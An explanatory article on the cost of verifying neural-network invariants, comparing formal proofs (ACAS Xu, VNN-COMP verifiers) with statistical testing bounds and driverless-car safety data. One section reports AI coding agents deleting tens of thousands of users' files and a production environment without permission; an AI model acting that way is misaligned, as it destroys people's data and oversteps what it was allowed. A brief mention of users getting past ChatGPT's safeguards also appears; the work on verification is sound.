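# What it costs to verify that a learned system keeps its invariants: formal proof and empirical testing compared

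## What is being checked, and what counts as cost

A neural network is a function that a computer fits to examples, unlike ordinary software, which a programmer writes. Neural networks now steer aircraft prototypes, sort medical questions and operate other people's computers. Verifying one means establishing that it keeps a property its users depend on, for instance that a collision-avoidance controller never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is dead ahead. Engineers can run the system many times and check its outputs, or they can prove mathematically that no permitted input breaks the property. Testing takes little effort to start but leaves some inputs unchecked. A proof covers every input in a specified range, but it can require more resources than are available, and some properties are ones nobody knows how to state formally.

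The term "learned system" covers a neural network and also any agent or controller whose behaviour comes from one.

### A function with fixed weights

A network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns the vector v into max(0, Wv + b), entry by entry. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed until someone retrains the network. Anyone who has the network's file can read them all.

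Reading a network's weights does not reveal what the network will do. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early and influential method for proving properties of ReLU networks, uses a toy network with one input, two ReLU units and one output that always equals the input. The weights into the two units are 1 and −1, as are the weights out, so the network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Changing the last weight from −1 to 1 makes it compute the absolute value of x instead. With two units, a reader can work this out by considering positive and negative x separately. Every ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear for any one pattern of ons and offs, so n units give up to 2ⁿ patterns to check. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, but that describes only the worst case. Most patterns never occur and good algorithms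 discard many more, though there are still too many for a person to check by eye.

### ACAS Xu

The network with 300 units comes from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have used it as a benchmark since 2017. The system's developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a concern for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 MB. Each network serves one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs, six layers of ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest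 score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. The third is that the system must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. Written out, it covers every input in these ranges:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
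| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly opposite) |
| v_own | own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| v_int | intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

For each such input, at least one of the four turn scores must be lower than the score for "clear of conflict". The property consists entirely of a few inequalities on five input numbers and five output numbers, and none of its terms need interpreting.

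Property 3 is also modest. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting, and a turn of 3 degrees per second will do little in that time. The property rules out one absurd answer, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the aircraft do not collide. Katz and colleagues leave to later work whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

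### Invariants, specifications and counterexamples

An invariant is a property that a system must keep in every situation within a stated range, such as "never give the all-clear with an intruder dead ahead". A specification is the invariant written out exactly, with the inputs it covers and the outputs it allows, like the table and the condition on the scores above.

A counterexample is one input on which the invariant fails or, for a system that acts over time, one sequence of inputs. It may be hard to find, but confirming it takes only one run of the network. Katz and colleagues found one for their eighth property, which applies when the network's previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large. The property allows only "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". On the input they found, the network gave neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had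 already revealed the same discrepancy, and the network was to be retrained to fix it.

Most tools for this work use a specification file that describes the counterexample, which confuses newcomers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that uses this format, in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no input fits the description, so the invariant holds, while "sat" means that a violating input exists.

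A method is sound if it never reports an invariant as proved when the invariant is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A method can be sound but incomplete. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, searches for a counterexample, then computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed, and returns "unknown" if those limits are too loose to settle the matter. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. A complete method can still run out of time, as Reluplex did on property 7, which concerned a single ACAS Xu network.

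### Three results that go by the name "verified"

In the strict sense, "verified" means proved for all inputs. Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tried it on. If the proofs are right, no input in the table's ranges produces the all-clear on those networks, however rare it is or hard an adversary looks for it.

People also use the word for a bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence. The failure rate is the probability that the system violates the invariant on a random input from a stated distribution. For example, a claim might be that, with 99% confidence, the rate is below one in ten thousand. Such a claim allows some failures, has a small chance of being wrong, and applies only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If the inputs the system meets in use are distributed differently, the bound may not hold. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report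 of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, describes similar limitations: these guarantees can miss rare events, are brittle when the distribution shifts, and are hard to combine with guarantees about the conventional software around the network. The workshop's participants still judged them more feasible for complex systems than worst-case proofs. Two of the contest's tools, NNV and n2v, offer a statistical method of this kind, and NNV's scales better to large networks than its exact analysis does. Supporting a claim of a lower failure rate takes more test runs.

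In its weakest sense, "verified" means only that a search, however clever, found no counterexample. A clear example from the contest is SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das. It spreads sample points evenly over the input range, picks those with the most extreme outputs, and uses optimisation to push the outputs further. If the extremes it reaches do not break the property, it returns "unsat". Das describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

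In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) credited SobolBox with 1,122 "unsat" answers in the main track and marked 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Because rounding differs between machines, they then rescored the contest, accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. SobolBox's credited "unsat" answers dropped by 382, and its incorrect ones rose by the same number, to 437. The looser rule slightly changes the question, so some of the 382 may be true of the specification as written. But the six other tools lost only 0 to 19 answers each in the rescoring. It seems that in a few hundred borderline cases, SobolBox's search had answered "unsat" where the other tools mostly had not.

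The format has only one word for an invariant that holds, so readers cannot tell from the score table alone what kind of evidence supports an entry. Large test campaigns outside the contest are ambiguous in the same way. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. These runs support a bound on the failure rate if engineers sample the encounters from a good model of real air traffic, but they are only a search for failures if engineers choose the encounters by hand. Either way, the runs do not prove that no faulty input exists, which is why Katz and colleagues considered them insufficient for the networks.

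### Four kinds of cost

Computing time and memory are the easiest costs to measure. The 42 proofs of property 3 took about 28,000 seconds in total (just under eight hours). Proving property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, took almost 110 hours for 41 networks, and attempts on four more timed out. Such figures quickly become outdated. The 2026 contest gave each tool 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, on a rented machine with at most 24 GB of graphics memory.

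Test runs should be counted separately because the amount of work in one run varies so much. For ACAS Xu alone, a run may take a few thousand multiplications or simulate a full encounter. For an agent, a run may be an hour of work on a copy of somebody's computer.

Expert labour is another cost. Someone has to write the specification, guide the proof if the tools cannot finish it alone, and decide which test outputs are wrong. The judge is the person, program or other model that makes that last decision. For property 3, the judge only has to compare five numbers, so its cost is negligible. Elsewhere, judging can be the largest cost, and *Science of Safe AI* lists the manual labelling of test data among the standing problems of testing. Building the tools also takes labour, though AI is changing that. Vibecheck, a verifier built at Stony Brook University in two months with the coding agent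 Claude Code, came second in the 2026 contest, with 3,108 problems settled.

The fourth cost is the size of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. For property 3 this includes the step from the English sentence to the table, the prover's code, the sensors that supply the five inputs, and the assumption that the file on the aircraft is the one the researchers analysed. It also includes the prover's arithmetic. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound for exact numbers, but their program used rounded ones for speed. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots (its basic algebraic step) and recomputed its working equations if the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers acknowledge that this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. A large trusted base adds no work at the time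 of the proof, but it leads later to further checking or to a failure that the proof appeared to exclude.

### The agent that must not delete files

A language model is a neural network that continues text. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the commands the model outputs, and feeds the results back to it as new text. Many developers let coding agents work directly on their own machines. One invariant they would all want is that the agent never deletes a file without permission.

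In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also removed about 7,300 files that were supposed to be deleted, so a ban on all deletion would have blocked legitimate work.

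The same thing happened in other ways that year. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, and wiped the personal folder instead. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the safeguard being tested correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target, but the test's clean-up step then reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a single call to a cloud provider that removed a storage volume and its backups at the software company PocketOS, without any file command.

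Nobody can yet turn this invariant into inequalities like those for property 3. The input is a conversation of varying length plus the state of a whole computer, so there is no short list of numbers to bound. The output is text, and whether that text deletes a file depends on what the machine does with it, including where a junction points. Whether the user permitted the deletion is even harder to formalize, because it depends on what the user meant.

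*Science of Safe AI* notes that properties that depend on meaning typically have no analytical form. OpenAI's technical documentation for GPT-5.6 gives an example of a definition in words instead. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the documentation puts deleting data without approval at severity level 3, a class of actions that users would not anticipate and would find unacceptable, and reports that such behaviour was more frequent in test simulations than with GPT-5.5. A judge who reads transcripts can apply the level 3 definition and count violations, but a network verifier cannot, because the definition gives it nothing to compute. For agents that call outside software, *Science of Safe AI* leaves open how to define a safe call and whether a guarantee is feasible at all.

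## Writing the invariant so that it can be checked

Someone has to write the specification before anyone can test or prove it, and for many systems writing it is the hardest part. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that works on formal verification, hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". Compilers and operating-system kernels are well suited to such specifications, but most systems are not. The way the invariant is written also largely determines how much work it takes to check.

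### Choosing the scope

A local property concerns all inputs close to one chosen input, while a global property concerns the system's whole input range. Image classifiers usually get local properties, because nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a stop sign". Instead, developers usually take a labelled photograph and require that small changes to it do not change the classifier's answer. The 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe included such properties for an image network with 138 million parameters, some of them allowing changes to only a single pixel. The contest's cersyve benchmark required properties to hold everywhere in a bounded state space, but its networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A wider range of inputs generally gives a verifier looser bounds and more cases to split, so global proofs are practical mainly for small networks.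 A local proof takes less computation, but each photograph needs its own, and the proofs do not cover pictures unlike any of those photographs.

Many useful properties lie in between, as ACAS Xu's property 3 does. Collins Aerospace supplied the contest with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of their properties are local and require the estimate to stay close when a few sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. To write a property of this second kind, an engineer has to know the right answer across the whole region.

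The writer must also choose whether the invariant covers one step or many. Property 3 restricts a single advisory, while "the aircraft never collide" concerns a sequence of them, so its specification must also describe how the aircraft move and what the intruder might do. Those assumptions can be wrong. The cersyve tool builds the system's dynamics and its controller into the network that the verifier receives, which turns a property of many steps into an ordinary query about one. However, this makes the network larger, and somebody has to justify the model of the dynamics.

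An invariant can cover every input in its range, or it can only limit the failure rate over the operating distribution, the inputs that the system receives in use. Ordinary testing is enough to check a failure-rate limit, even for systems too large for any verifier, but the limit can stop holding as conditions change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a clean record over a million miles. The record may stop applying once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

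Finally, someone decides whether to identify violations with an exact rule or a judge. Writing an exact rule takes expert time once. A judge needs only a paragraph of instructions, but it adds a cost to every test, and its errors limit how low a failure rate the tests can establish. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. Level 1 relies on the intuition of human judges, and level 2 on an opaque AI system's interpretation of a plain-language rule. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, like property 3. Level 4 combines formal logic with neural networks that stand in for concepts nobody can define. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

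For the agent that must not delete files, a developer could write a level 3 rule that a program can check: no process the agent starts may delete anything whose real location, after following all junctions, is outside a named folder. The rule would have covered the files lost through junctions if they lay outside the folder, but not the PocketOS deletion, which went through a cloud provider. It also checks location because that is easy to compute, although the user cares about whether the deletion was permitted.

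### How "means the same" becomes a box

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much can change between an invariant in English and the inequalities that a verifier receives. It uses two small networks that screen messages to chatbots. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other recognises medical questions. The invariant is that each network must recognise every sentence that means the same as a known example.

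Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, set out the method behind the benchmark. They start with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate variants with typing errors, missing or reordered words, and rephrasings by a language model called Vicuna. Sentence-BERT, a separate network, then turns each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. In the contest the list has 30 numbers. If x_ij is the j-th number for variant i, the specification covers every point z for which

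min_i x_ij ≤ z_j ≤ max_i x_ij, for j = 1, …, 30.

The invariant covers the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the variants. At every point in the box, the screening network must score "positive" above "negative". The network has 128 ReLU units and about 4,000 parameters. The contest allowed 20 seconds for each of 1,080 boxes, or six hours in all.

Almost none of the points in a box correspond to a sentence, because sentences are separate points and the box is continuous. A verifier may therefore return a counterexample that no user could type. Nobody can run the embedding backwards to recover a sentence from an arbitrary point, so a reviewer cannot tell from the 60 limits which sentences they cover.

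The box also leaves out paraphrases. If the variant generator did not produce a wording, its embedding may well fall outside. Casadio and colleagues measure this by what they call generalisability, the share of a target set of paraphrases that lands inside the verified boxes. Smaller boxes are easier to prove but contain fewer paraphrases. Boxes drawn around variants were easier to prove and contained more paraphrases than cubes drawn around single sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

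A worse problem is a sentence that falls inside the box but means something else. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about being a machine. If its embedding lies in a verified box, the network is proven to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues can shrink a box to exclude each such sentence, moving the face that removes the fewest good sentences, but this works only for sentences already in the data. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the variants, would fit better. However, the number of operations needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variants in 30 dimensions, while a box needs only 30 intervals.

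The judgement about meaning now depends on Vicuna and Sentence-BERT, so both belong to the trusted base. Vicuna also rephrased "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?" The proof covers only the small network that comes after these two models.

### Can anyone write down the properties that matter most?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI in general. They propose a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in dangerous systems. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even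 though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

The world model is needed because harm depends on outcomes. Property 3 relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts that appear in neither. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this example is hard. One could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

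Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, engineers would start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips, that comes with physics-based proofs. They would then combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the components. The near-term examples are narrower than "no harm" and include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

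Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that proofs about code are useful but doubts that they can guarantee outcomes in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating years of a human body's functioning, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. The model would also need starting data, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that proposals for such guarantees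 require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

One commenter called Dickson's article a straw man because a system can block a list of pathogens without simulating bodies. That reply is fair where the list is the specification. But Dickson also quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as hoping to bound the "risk of harmful applications" for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that goal.

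Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's article that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. His aim is to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on, rather than to prove that a general AI will behave well. Another commenter thought even this was too hopeful. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is far less clear how to state that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the checker would need a description of every system the program might touch.

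Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by proposing that the model include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, presumably with data, which brings back many of the problems of testing. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but people might still be unable to read such a model, and a verifier might be unable to handle it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability where the model has to include human behaviour.

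Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental and not just practical, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is weak evidence for this, since checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers often manage it in practice.

Proving has become much easier since that exchange. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has more than met that forecast. Metz reported in The New York Times in 2026 that OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week, and that companies are now applying similar methods to software. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. Metz notes that someone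 must still specify how a software application should behave.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024, at first under David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks it against such guarantees.

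ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools and would broaden the tools instead, because general models were improving so quickly. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann revised the programme's thesis. She put the money moved to tooling at £18 million and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Cybersecurity is the first application. The tooling work is fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated in May. The programme ends in late 2027.

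The programme now starts with software, where specifications are comparatively easy to write, though Ammann does not present the change as a judgement about whether anyone can specify harm. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the search for proofs, and part of the budget goes to tools that help people audit them.

### When the specification is wrong

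Foretellix's *Can autonomy-grade V&V make AI safer?* (2025) defines a "spec bug" as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". The company, which sells tools for checking autonomous vehicles, calls such bugs perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy.

A specification that is too weak is dangerous partly because the verifier returns a proof, so nobody has a reason to look again. An overly strict one is easier to catch because it produces a counterexample, which somebody then examines. If someone writing property 3 typed 15,000 feet instead of 1,500 as the minimum distance and left the maximum at 1,800, no input would satisfy both limits, and the verifier would correctly return "unsat" for any network.

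AI makes it easier to produce specifications without understanding them. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Hillel Wayne (2026) found the word "Claude" in 4% of the specifications on GitHub written in TLA+, a language for describing how systems should behave. Wayne had recommended AI to TLA+ experts a year earlier, but reports poor results when beginners rely on it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein run the verification company Proofcraft, and Klein was first author of the 2009 paper on the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. The same article reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the code with its own tests.

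AI can also help find these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise a proposed specification, or produce cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A person who knows what the system is for can then decide which specification is right without reading either formula.

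## How many tests a claim about failure rate needs

An engineer who has a specification and a judge can run the system on many inputs and count the violations. The number of runs needed depends on how low a failure rate the engineer wants to claim and how confident the claim must be.

### When every test passes

Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is above some limit ε, this probability is less than e^(−εn). The engineer chooses a small number δ, the acceptable chance that a system above the limit passes anyway, and runs enough tests to bring e^(−εn) down to δ:

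n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so n is about 3/ε. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten thousand therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a violation. A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many tests, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% needs only 2.3 times as many. Civil aviation often requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

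The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on how likely the system was to be below the limit before testing.

A system that meets the limit can also fail the procedure. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it gets through 30,000 tests without a violation only 22% of the time, and if its rate is a tenth of the limit, it does so 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

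### When some tests fail

A single violation does not ruin the claim, but it raises the count. The standard calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the failure rate ε at which k or fewer failures in n tests would have probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k

When k = 0, this equation becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, the case above. For larger k it can be solved numerically, which gives the following results at 95% confidence.

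| Failures seen | n × ε | Tests for a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Hours for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 6.3 billion |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 | 17.0 billion |

The engineer has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Planning 30,000 tests but extending to 47,400 if one fails gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises the probability that a system exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%.

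The counts also assume that nobody changes the system after the failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Retraining a network raises the same problem, discussed later under updates.

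Sometimes the engineer wants to know the rate itself, and not just that it is below a limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is, gives the number of tests that puts the observed rate within ±ε of the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a failure rate to within ±10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes 184 million tests, whereas 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁴. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number needed when failures are rare, because the test results then vary less. If the true rate is around one in a thousand, about 384,000 tests are enough for the same ±10⁻⁴. In both estimates, halving the margin takes four times as many tests, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

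### More invariants and larger networks

Most systems have more than one invariant. If every test passes on all k of them, the engineer can treat "all k hold" as a single invariant, and 3/ε tests are enough. If some invariants fail and the engineer still wants to vouch for those that passed, more tests are needed, because the engineer could be misled about any of up to k invariants. Limiting the probability of this to δ/k for each invariant keeps the total at or below δ and requires ln(k/δ)/ε tests. That is ln(k/δ)/ln(1/δ) times the zero-failure count, which at 95% confidence is 1.8 times for ten invariants, 3.3 for a thousand and 5.6 for a million. The invariants need not be independent, but the engineer must choose them before looking at the results.

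An invariant that applies only in rare situations takes more tests to check, because only tests in those situations count. If one random encounter in a thousand met the conditions of ACAS Xu's property 3, collecting 30,000 relevant tests would take 30 million encounters.

None of these formulas includes the size of the network, so the engineer needs the same 30,000 tests for an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters as for a language model with a trillion. But the time per run differs. For ACAS Xu, 30,000 runs take about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If one run of an agent takes an hour, 30,000 runs take 3.4 years of machine time, although a thousand copies running in parallel could finish in 30 hours. A person who spent ten minutes judging each transcript would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years.

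### One failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that the most critical software is as reliable as it needs to be. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running together the first failure would come after 114 years.

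They also examined the common shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the system is fast and that a test takes as long as real use. A flight controller may handle ten inputs a second, so a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and that can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same target, or 16 days if it received one input a month. They exclude such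 cases because real-time systems are rarely this slow.

Small networks, however, run much faster than real time. Three billion runs of an ACAS Xu network take about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. The difficulty is then finding three billion realistic inputs and knowing the right answer for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that faster computers have made very long test campaigns feasible in simulation, but add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget.

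### What driverless cars have shown

In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

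Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, developers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Their figures are also low, because they treated the human rate as exactly known and fixed, although it had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

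These comparisons approximate the number of deaths by a normal curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two car-industry models for doing this, arguing that the curve is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for the 20% improvement, where the 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, but it matters much more for large improvements. For an 80% reduction, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which must be wrong because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

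Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* puts the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at more than 4,000 vehicles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed 275 million in early July.

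That does not establish the zero-failure claim, because there has been a death. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If the invariant is "no fatal crash involving the car", this one failure raises the requirement to 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach around April 2027 at its recent pace. If the invariant covers only deaths that the car causes, the crash may not count, but then the human benchmark must also include only deaths that the driver causes. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At its recent pace, the fleet would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles.

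Claims about less severe outcomes are easier to settle because those outcomes are more common and the difference is larger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But Waymo collected this data while carrying the public, so it does not refute RAND's conclusion about what developers can show before release.

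### Starting from a prior belief

A tester who already has good reason to trust a system might need fewer tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the effect of such trust using Bayesian statistics, in which the tester states a degree of belief before testing and updates it with the results. If the tester begins with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is only 50%, so claiming a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing without failure.

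In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model with a prior belief, the belief counts as b hours of failure-free testing, and the median becomes b + t₀. A tester who runs the system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours must have started with a belief worth 999,000 hours, so almost all of the claim rests on the belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify beliefs this strong. Even if a process has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, a tester who had no earlier opinion of it can give the eleventh only an 11/12, or 92%, probability of being ultra-reliable.

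Conservative Bayesian inference is a later method that needs less detail about the tester's opinions. In one form, the tester states only a probability π that the system never violates the invariant at all. The calculation then makes the worst assumption about the remaining 1 − π, which is that it all sits just above the limit ε, where a bad system has the best chance of passing. After n tests without failure, the probability that the rate exceeds ε is at most

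(1 − π) e^(−εn) / (π + (1 − π) e^(−εn))

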